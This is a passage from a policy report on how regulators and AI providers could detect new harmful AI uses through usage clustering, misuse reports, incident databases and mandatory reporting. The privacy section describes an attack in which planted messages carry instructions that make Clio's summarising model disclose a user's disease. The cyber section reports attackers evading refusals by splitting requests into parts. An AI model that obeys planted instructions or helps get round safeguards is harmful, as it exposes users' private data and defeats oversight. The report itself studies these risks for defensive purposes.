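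OpenAI has since released regular updates. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September 2026, a delay of only about a month. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks. Growth like this is a useful early signal, but a regulator would still need to find out what kinds of documents people were producing and whether clinicians relied on them.

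In 2026, Microsoft published a study of how people use its Copilot assistant for health questions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the study's method resembles Clio's, with software removing personal details before a language model summarises, clusters and names the conversations.

Google's largest study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 14.6 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. The researchers clustered the interactions, discarded clusters with fewer than ten users, and matched the rest to official lists of occupations, work tasks and everyday activities. A use that made up one in a million interactions would appear about 15 times, enough to pass the ten-user minimum if those interactions came from different people and formed one cluster. But the researchers would then match it to a category that existed before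 the use did. Iscenko and colleagues ask how they might better detect "entirely new, AI-enabled work categories".

Tucker-Ray and colleagues studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They published roughly 800 clusters without looking at any images or individual prompts. For recreational use, they kept only clusters that matched trends already reported in the media or in blog posts. This filter suited a study of viral trends, but a team trying to detect new dangerous uses would need to examine the clusters it removed.

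In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reported the results of a pilot in which outside groups designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. The groups were from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Such tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

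The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can easily mislead. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. It also warns that two runs on the same data give different clusters, so an apparent rise in a cluster's size may not be real. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. A detection team could therefore use clustering to discover a use, write a classifier for it, and apply that classifier to older records to establish when the use began and how fast it grew.

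### Attacks on the privacy of usage data

Providers would have good reason to release less if published clusters exposed individual users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for such exposure by hiding fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings, known as canaries, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing canaries revealed at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering out identifying strings eliminated the leaks but reduced the published clusters from 54 to 32. The filter had patterns for recognising the canaries, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar identifiers. Mehta did not test Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

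Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker writes messages similar to the target's conversation so that k-means will group them with it. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 messages, and Clio keeps the cluster only if the target's conversation joins it. The planted messages also contain instructions that lead the summarising model to name the disease in the cluster description.

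The researchers tried this on 100 synthetic medical chats, mixed with 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public dataset. When the system used Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for an educated guess. An attacker who answered only when a matching cluster appeared did so in 17 per cent of cases and was always right. The paper's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from a version of the system that used Alibaba's Qwen models.

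Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate of the cautious attack on Claude models fell from 26 per cent among 1,000 chats to 2 per cent among 100,000. Across four families of models, Clio's final privacy check approved all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk to the researchers and listed defences it was exploring, but questioned how feasible the attack was. In its appendix to the 2026 pilot, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is impractical because an attacker would not know the study's question or dates, and the planted messages would have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not identify anyone. Annamalai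 and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider a research partner, or someone close to one, who knows the study's design in advance. The tests suggest that such attacks would rarely succeed on a large sample, but one that did could expose a person's illness.

A stronger defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can noticeably change the published result. Formally, for any two datasets that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results:

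P(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept ε at or below 0.04 for their statistics, so adding or removing one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4 per cent, apart from δ. They used Google's Urania system. *Urania* (2025), the paper that introduced it, points out that earlier systems, including Clio, offered no formal guarantee. In Annamalai and colleagues' tests, even a weak setting of Urania, with ε at 25, reduced the cautious attacker's accuracy on Claude models from 100 to 48 per cent. One of those researchers, Peter Kairouz, works at Google.

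This protection makes rare uses harder to find. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Google method that extracts keywords from each conversation, adds noise to the counts, and builds topics only from keywords above a threshold. The method is designed to suppress rare keywords, which could include the earliest term for a new use. Larger minimum cluster sizes also hide rare uses. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies, and an increase from 50 to 500 would delay detection in the earlier example by about ten months. Safety runs have no such minimum, so the company could still see a use long before the public did.

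### What usage data leaves out

Even without a minimum size, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single catastrophic misuse. It also cannot reliably identify a user's intent. Someone can present a harmful request as research, or split it between several chatbots so that no company sees all of it. Conversations also don't show what happened afterwards. A provider may see a landlord asking for help scoring tenants without learning whether any of them lost their homes as a result.

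Business use is a particularly large gap, because many Annex III uses, such as hiring, lending and insurance, take place inside organisations. The results in the Clio paper and in Anthropic's 2026 pilot exclude business customers. Google's ATLAS lacks the content of paid requests from software developers, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. Anthropic includes some developer traffic in its safety runs, but leaves out certain customers with zero-retention agreements, under which it does not keep their conversations. A company could build a harmful hiring tool on one of these services without it appearing in any of the published figures.

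Each provider also sees only its own traffic. If it bans a group of users and their activity falls, they may have moved to a competitor. Use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaves no central record. The nudification sites that labelled their model as Qwen might therefore have escaped monitoring by the largest chatbot companies.

### What researchers and regulators can see

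Researchers can download aggregate data and a description of the methods from OpenAI's *Data download*, and Anthropic has released the cluster data from its pilot. Partners in the pilot could choose the questions, but Anthropic ran the analysis and never showed them a conversation. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that could help people break its rules. It edited or removed fewer than 5 per cent of the clusters in each study, mostly where they described ways around its safeguards, and passed evidence of misuse to its own safety team. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the first results appeared in August, by which time a use that doubles every three months would have quadrupled.

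These programmes are voluntary, and neither Article 21 nor Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires providers to search their records for new uses and report what they find. Article 21 lets authorities request the logs of a high-risk system, but it will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until December 2027, and it does not cover unlisted uses. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply with the Act.

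Asking for transcripts with the names removed would create its own privacy problems. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines how AI agents can identify people from redacted interviews and anonymised ChatGPT logs by combining small details with public information. A chatbot's follow-up questions make this easier because users reveal a little more with each answer. Search data poses similar risks. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes testers using Google's Gemini to link search records that seemed to come from the same person and match them to named individuals. The dataset had been anonymised for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to share search data with competitors.

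A regulator could avoid handling transcripts by sending the provider a question to answer from its own records, as Anthropic's research partners did. To interpret the answer, the regulator would need the sample size, the minimum cluster size, the exact wording of the question and which customers were excluded. It should also ask for the same measurement for each of several past months, because how widely people use a system is a factor under Article 7, and a single count cannot show whether that use is growing.

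## What providers' misuse reports reveal, and how late

AI companies voluntarily publish some of their safety teams' findings in misuse reports, which they often call threat reports. These describe people who used a chatbot or coding tool for fraud, espionage or another banned purpose. They include details that usage statistics leave out, such as who was responsible and what they were trying to do. However, they appear weeks or months after the events and cover only the cases a company chooses to publish.

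### How a case reaches the public

A case can begin with an automated filter, an internal investigation or an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes examples of all three. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous, and staff investigated further partly because the work was to take place at a military institute. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to fake political posts in Kenya.

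Investigators then look for linked accounts and try to work out who runs them, using account records, public sources and outside research. The company bans the accounts, adjusts its filters to recognise similar behaviour and, where it sees fit, informs authorities and other companies. It then decides which cases to publish and what to leave out. In one fraud case, Anthropic left details about the apps out of its report but shared those details with Apple and Google.

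So some people learn of a case well before the public does. But "authorities" can mean police or intelligence agencies, so the regulator responsible for a list of AI uses may learn of the case only when the provider publishes it.

A ban does not always end the activity. The operator of the service behind the virus request regained access within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Banning the consultant did not affect the finished system because it runs without Claude.

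### What each company covers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came out on 25 February. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes a series, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), including editions on 8 September and 16 November. The table compares these reports with Anthropic's report of 10 September.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Activity disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 | Its "latest threat disruptions" | Developments since its May 2026 report |
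| Harm areas | Cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, unauthorised copying of models | Scams, covert influence operations, suspicious approaches to US officials and analysts | Mainly cyberattacks and espionage |
| Selection | The "most notable and novel" cases | Seven case studies | Misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools |
| Main evidence | Account activity, public sources, outside tips | Users' prompts, public sources | Gemini activity, breach investigations, Google's own research |

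The last column shows the evidence Google listed for its May edition. It includes work by Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches for the victims, so Google can sometimes see what an attack did as well as what the attacker typed. OpenAI had less evidence in its scam cases. One group's prompts suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Anthropic similarly cannot see what happens to an influence operation's content after it leaves Claude, and relies on public sources to judge how far it spread.

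Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse", so the number of cases in each harm area does not show how common that harm is. The number of pages on each area does not show this either. In Anthropic's table of contents, influence operations take up 40 pages and scams and fraud take up four, but most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention, while the one fraud case involved at least 25,000 people.

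A count of everything the investigators examined, including what turned out to be harmless, would be a better guide to how often misuse occurs. In one such count, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

### How long publication takes

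Publication delay is the time between an activity, or the company's response to it, and the report that makes it public. Many cases are dated only by month or season, so the table gives a range for those.

| Case | Dated event | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 364 days |
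| False claims about Moldova's president | Spread before the election of 28 September 2025 | 10 September 2026 | At least 347 days |
| Dating app fraud | Anthropic observed it in April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 133–162 days |
| Virus research request | A filter blocked it in May 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 102–132 days |
| Social media profiling platform | Anthropic banned the account in June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 72–101 days |
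| Fake law firms that target fraud victims | The FBI issued an alert on 13 August 2025 | 25 February 2026 (OpenAI) | 196 days |
| Google's findings for late 2025 | Activity from October to December 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 43–134 days |

The individual cases took between 72 and 364 days to appear. The shortest possible delay in Anthropic's report is 10 days, for an account banned on 31 August. For an account banned on 1 December, the delay would be 283 days. A use that doubles every three months grows by about 70 per cent in 72 days and about 16-fold in 364.

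Part of the delay comes from publishing cases in batches. If cases arise at a steady rate, the average case waits half the time between reports, plus however long the company needs to prepare the report. Google published five editions between 5 November 2025 and 16 November 2026, an average of 94 days apart, so batching added about 47 days. Anthropic's threat reports of November 2025 and September 2026 were ten months apart, so batching added about five months. Companies could remove this part of the delay by publishing each case when it is ready.

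There also seems to have been a delay before Anthropic banned the fake news network. Anthropic detected signs of coordination in September 2025, and its report covers only activity it disrupted from December onwards. If it banned the network in that period, it did so at least 81 days after the first signs.

Others sometimes publish before the providers do. The FBI warned about the fake law firms more than six months before OpenAI's report. In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the methods used in the Russian espionage case, two months before Anthropic did. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on the company apparently behind the profiling platform, using a leaked sales brochure. The brochure's contents closely match what Anthropic later saw. A detection team that followed up such brochures could have known three years earlier what the company wanted to build.

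### New uses or old crimes done faster

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that the people it had banned were using AI to speed up existing methods and were not gaining new ways to attack. The following month, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identified a shift beyond such productivity gains to new malicious software that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs.

The 2026 reports mostly support OpenAI's view of methods, but they also show how much difference speed can make. OpenAI noted in February that romance scams are far older than AI. It also found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. Anthropic found that none of the cyberattacks in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, but that individuals were now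 running campaigns that would previously have needed a team, and that some breaches took only two or three hours. SecurityWeek likewise described a group from Google's September report as one of many using AI as a "force multiplier".

Google's next edition described a more automated attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers' tools succeeded on their own but left conspicuous traces because they favoured speed over stealth. The attack was new because it didn't need a person to carry it out, although its purpose, breaking into computers, was old.

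The dating app case shows how a familiar fraud can grow. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas on them, which sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. Anthropic had reported a smaller, related scheme in 2025, in which a bot wrote dating messages for other scammers. Anyone who treated that report as an early signal had some time to prepare for a larger version.

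The same case was hard to detect from individual messages because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play or use of a companion app, with neither the deception nor the charges visible. Finding such a scheme requires comparing many conversations or accounts, as Clio does.

Surveillance has changed in a similar way. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that monitors religious groups once employed many teams of analysts but is now a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. One consultant appears to have built the system in Mali, which was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. States have long spied on dissidents, but the cost of hiring analysts and engineers used to limit how many people they could watch.

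Writing software for conventional weapons is the clearest candidate for a new dangerous use of AI. Anthropic calls it a new category of misuse and describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The category is new to Anthropic's reports, but the developers already had the hardware and expertise and used Claude for the programming. Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered such weapons programmes by examining recovered weapons. An AI company can sometimes detect one much earlier, while the software is still being written.

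An old crime done faster can still matter to someone maintaining a list of AI uses, because the Article 7 criteria include how widely a system is used. However, adding a new entry would do little in most of these cases, because fraud and hacking are already illegal and the people involved are unlikely to submit their systems for a conformity assessment. The EU AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

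The reports are weaker on harmful uses by lawful businesses, which are the main concern of Annex III. They focus on hackers, propagandists and fraudsters, and none of Anthropic's seven harm areas covers hiring, lending or insurance. A bank whose AI tool treats loan applicants unfairly is therefore unlikely to appear in them.

### An outside check from criminals' own computers

AI coding tools often leave a log of the user's prompts on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected many such logs, from several AI companies' tools, on the machines of people it considered malicious. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) sorts the activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and searching for security flaws. These categories broadly match the companies' own published accounts of cyber misuse.

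Talos and Anthropic disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but Biasini of Talos found that skill still largely determined the results. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built far more capable ones.

The difference may come from how each group obtained its cases. Anthropic selected its most notable ones, so novices who achieved something unusual are overrepresented. Talos relied on people who had left their logs behind by mistake, which skews its sample towards careless users. Neither sample can show how well a typical attacker performs.

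Safeguards also look less effective in the logs. Biasini found that most users got past them without any sophisticated technique, whichever company's model they used, and that one switched to an uncensored model. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user but was less reliable when the same user broke the work into smaller parts.

Independent samples like these could help estimate how much misuse a company misses. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If a company catches *a* offenders, outsiders independently find *b* on the same company's systems, and *c* people appear in both groups, the total is roughly:

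total ≈ (a × b) ÷ c

Suppose a company banned 800 offenders and outsiders found 50, of whom the company had already banned 20. That is 40 per cent of the outsiders' group, so if the company had caught the same share of all offenders, the estimated total would be 2,000. The method assumes that being in one group does not make someone more likely to be in the other. If careless offenders are easier for everyone to catch, the overlap will be too large and the true total will be higher than the estimate. To try this, Talos and the AI companies would need to share enough information to recognise the same person in both sets of records.

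### What would make the reports comparable

Adding up the accounts that companies ban can overstate the number of separate operations, because one operation may use many accounts. In Anthropic's report, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts, two linked Iranian units used 16 between them, and a campaign to copy Claude's abilities used nearly 5,000 in one of its two pools of accounts. Several companies can also count the same operation, since the dating app studio used models from more than one provider and Google's reports cover misuse of other companies' tools.

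Anthropic has come close to a standard format in a separate study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised each account's activity. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an account of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic matched this activity to known attacker tactics and found that 67.3 per cent of the accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Because Anthropic put every account through the same process, a later study could measure change. But a catalogue of known tactics has no place for a new one, so the format would also need a field for behaviour that matches none of them.

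Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, an existing standard with six categories based on how far content spreads. Most of the operations it rated were in the second or third category, and one reached the fourth. Other harm areas would benefit from a similar scale. The fields below would address the problems described above.

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Dates of first known activity, detection, ban, notice to authorities and publication | To measure each stage of the delay |
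| How the company found the case | To show which detection methods work |
| Purpose, setting, user and people affected | To compare the case with entries on a legal list |
| Closest known category, or "none" | To make new uses easy to search for |
| Numbers of accounts, operators and victims, given separately | To avoid treating 29 accounts as 29 offenders |
| Source of each figure | To separate measurements from an offender's boasts |
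| Other AI providers involved, with a shared case number | To avoid counting one operation twice |
| Total cases reviewed and the rule for choosing which to publish | To show how unusual the published cases are |

Publishing some of these fields too soon could help offenders, especially the details of how the company detected the misuse. Companies could give the full record to a regulator promptly and publish a shorter version later.

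The EU AI Act does not require companies to publish misuse reports. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but an incident counts as serious only if it has led to certain kinds of harm, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, which covers one known category of misuse. A provider that discovers a new kind of fraud and bans the people responsible before anyone loses money would probably not have to tell a regulator under either law.

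## Reading incident records, complaints and mandatory reports

Providers' misuse reports focus on people who broke a company's rules. Harm from a lawful product is more likely to appear in a news story, a complaint to a consumer agency or a mandatory report. These records can reveal uses that no provider was looking for. But they depend on someone noticing the harm, connecting it with AI and reporting it, which takes time and leaves out many cases.

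### How the main databases collect incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largest database. The database separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. Language models discard the events that involve no harm or plausible risk, summarise the rest, and compare each one with the ten most similar existing entries to avoid duplicates.

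The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew by about 630 entries between 10 November and 2 December 2026, or roughly 29 a day. Many entries describe no harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found earlier in the year that more than a third were hazards. Some hazards are only warnings, such as Elon Musk's remarks in interviews about human extinction. Regulators still use the database. The European Commission, for example, analysed 3,791 of its incidents for its first yearly review.

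Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a harm or near harm involving AI. But Mengesha and colleagues found that just 123 named contributors had sent in 84 per cent of the submissions.

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a narrower list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It grades each case by its evidence. A case is "confirmed" if, for example, the AI provider or the victim states that the attacker used AI, "strong" if a credible security firm infers it from traces such as AI-written code, and "suspected" if the evidence is thin. Half the cases are confirmed, but only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The number of cases rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 by mid-November 2026. Some of that rise may come from companies publishing more misuse reports, since the list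 draws on them.

### Complaints from the public

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The center's report for that year was the first to count AI-assisted crime separately. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts reported losses from these crimes at $893 million and says the bureau warned that the true figure could be higher. Someone deceived by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, and so may not mention AI in their complaint.

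The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, has tried to correct for unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the federation's estimate of total losses in 2025, which is over seven times what people reported to the FBI. The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. It seems to have applied the same correction to every kind of fraud, which would not account for victims who reported a crime without realising that AI was involved.

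The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects complaints about companies. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a database of complaints against developers including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. For *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, Gizmodo obtained a year of complaints about ChatGPT, which ranged from trouble cancelling a subscription to worsening mental illness. There were only 93, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. So few complaints cannot show a trend, but their text is more useful because a person can describe a new harm before any agency has a category for it.

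| Source | Latest count | What one entry represents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 by 2 December 2026 | A group of news stories about an incident or hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Numbered up to 1,828 by mid-November 2026 | A harm or near harm accepted by an editor |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | 289 by 17 November 2026 | A published cyberattack with stated or suspected AI use |
| FBI | More than 22,000 in 2025 | A complaint that mentions AI |
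| FTC | About 200 in 2025 | A complaint against a major AI company |

### What companies must report

A company may know of a harm that no journalist has heard about, so mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps. The table lists four legal duties specific to AI.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Covers Annex III uses from December 2027 |
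| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, as above | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Catastrophic harm; injury or death after model theft or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
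| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot feature that injured 500 people in separate incidents would not meet that definition. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a lower threshold for harm, but it applies only to systems already classed as high-risk, so the provider of an unlisted use does not have to report incidents under it.

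Article 55 is the most likely of the four to catch a new consumer use, because it covers serious harm from a model however people use it. The provider still has to learn of the harm and connect it to the model, and apps built on less capable models fall outside the rule. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. An analyst outside those authorities may therefore see none of the reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, argues that even the EU's deadlines of 2 to 15 days can be slow in an emergency.

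US securities law applies to more companies and requires those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to tell investors about risks that could affect the business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

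The filings also give little early warning. When a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, it had been involved in an incident of that type in the previous year only 6 per cent of the time. Most companies added such risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, so their disclosures mainly followed the general discussion of AI.

### Which harms reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the case must fit that database's definition. If half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, only one in 64 would pass all six. The real proportions are unknown, but even if they are fairly high, only a small share of cases would get through.

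Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to be recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that submissions to the AI Incident Database came almost exclusively from English-language media. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9 per cent of incidents in AIAAIC, another public database, took place in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. The people affected may not have the money to sue, and journalists may not notice the pattern.

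This matters for Annex III, which mostly covers decisions of that kind. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, while employment, pricing and profiling together accounted for five. These numbers partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Atherton searched for older reports from Kosovo after seeing fake election videos there, so the resulting cluster does not show that Kosovo has an unusual number of incidents.

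Incident counts also depend on public interest, which changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that more attention to AI produces more incident reports, and that journalists may stop covering a harm once it becomes routine. A count can therefore rise because of more harm, more use or more coverage. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but it is impossible to tell from that growth rate alone which of the three explains it.

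### How drug regulators look for signals

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but nobody reports the people who took a drug without trouble, so the reports alone cannot show what share of patients a drug harms. Regulators instead check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

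The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, measures this:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

For AI, *a* would be the number of reports that link a given use to a given harm, and *b* the number that link the same use to other harms. *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other uses. Under a common rule, the result counts as a possible signal if *a* is at least 3, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the use and the harm were unrelated.

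Suppose a database holds 2,000 records, 40 of which concern a new kind of app that tells people how much medicine to take.

| | Physical injury | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing apps | a = 12 | b = 28 | 40 |
| All other uses | c = 98 | d = 1,862 | 1,960 |

Injuries make up 30 per cent of the records about dosing apps and 5 per cent of the rest, so the PRR is 6. Chi-squared is about 42 after a standard correction for small numbers. The apps pass all three tests, so an analyst should now read the 12 cases.

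A PRR of 6 means that injuries make up six times as large a share of reports about dosing apps as of reports about other AI, which does not show that the apps are six times as dangerous. Drug regulators treat such a result as a reason to investigate. They check whether the timing makes sense and whether something else could have caused the harm, then look for studies that count users as well as victims.

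### How one news wave creates a false signal

Suppose the analyst finds that 11 of the 12 injury records describe the same poisoning. Newspapers covered the hospital admission, then the lawsuit, then a politician's response, and the database recorded each as a new event. Merging the 11 records into one leaves two injuries among 30 records, or 6.7 per cent. The PRR falls to 1.3 and there are fewer than three cases, so the signal disappears.

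This can easily happen in the OECD monitor, which adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as separate events. On 1 December 2026, it added an entry about New Mexico suing xAI over sexual images made with Grok, 11 months after the surge in such images on X.

Mengesha and colleagues measured the problem by searching the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues avoid some of this inflation by counting a harmful event and any later lawsuit or investigation as one incident. They merged three databases this way and counted 9,001 incidents from 2016 to early September 2026.

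De-duplication does not remove every effect of publicity. A widely publicized poisoning may prompt other people to report real injuries that they would not otherwise have reported. If publicity doubles only the injury reports about dosing apps, the PRR rises even though the apps are no more harmful than before. The PRR stays the same if all reports about the apps double, because *a* and *b* then double together.

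Publicity about a different use can hide a signal. If 600 records of robotaxi crashes, all involving injuries, were added to the original table, injuries would make up 27 per cent of the records about other uses, and the PRR for dosing apps would drop from 6 to 1.1. The analyst could prevent this by recalculating the ratio without the largest categories.

### Comparing harm with use

Once a possible signal passes these checks, the next step is to estimate how many people use the product. Mengesha and colleagues did this for the self-harm example by combining OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use, assuming that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT.

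| US conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users sought support about suicide or self-harm | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| The chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The share of harmful responses fell by almost half, but their number rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". They use "escalating" when harm per use rises while use is growing or steady, "concentrating" when harm per use rises as use falls, and "receding" when neither is rising. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 59 per cent and "escalating" 10 per cent. The rest could not be classified.

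Someone maintaining a legal list needs both the incident rate and the total number of incidents. A falling rate suggests that safeguards are improving, but a growing total may still justify a control. Usage data from providers would make the comparison much more reliable, especially for a new use that surveys do not yet cover.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm. An analyst has to specify the harm before estimating its trend. They also could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attempts usually go unreported.

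### Errors in the labels

The PRR has a similar limitation because it needs a label for each use, and fixed labels can hide a new use, as they do in usage data. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a map that places incidents with similar wording close together. A detection team could search that map for uses that don't have a label yet.

Language models now assign many of the labels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. On its agreement scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative scores are worse than chance. The experts scored only 0.31 with each other on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. Four of the models scored below zero on risk level against the experts' agreed answers.

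The researchers then rewrote the instructions, and the best model matched the experts. They tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for other incidents. Newer models do well on simpler labels. Allmendinger and colleagues checked one against a human coder on 100 incidents and found agreement of 0.92 on labels such as the type of harm and who suffered it. They did not have it judge an incident's level of risk under the Act, which is the label a regulator would most want.

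### Why harm records arrive late

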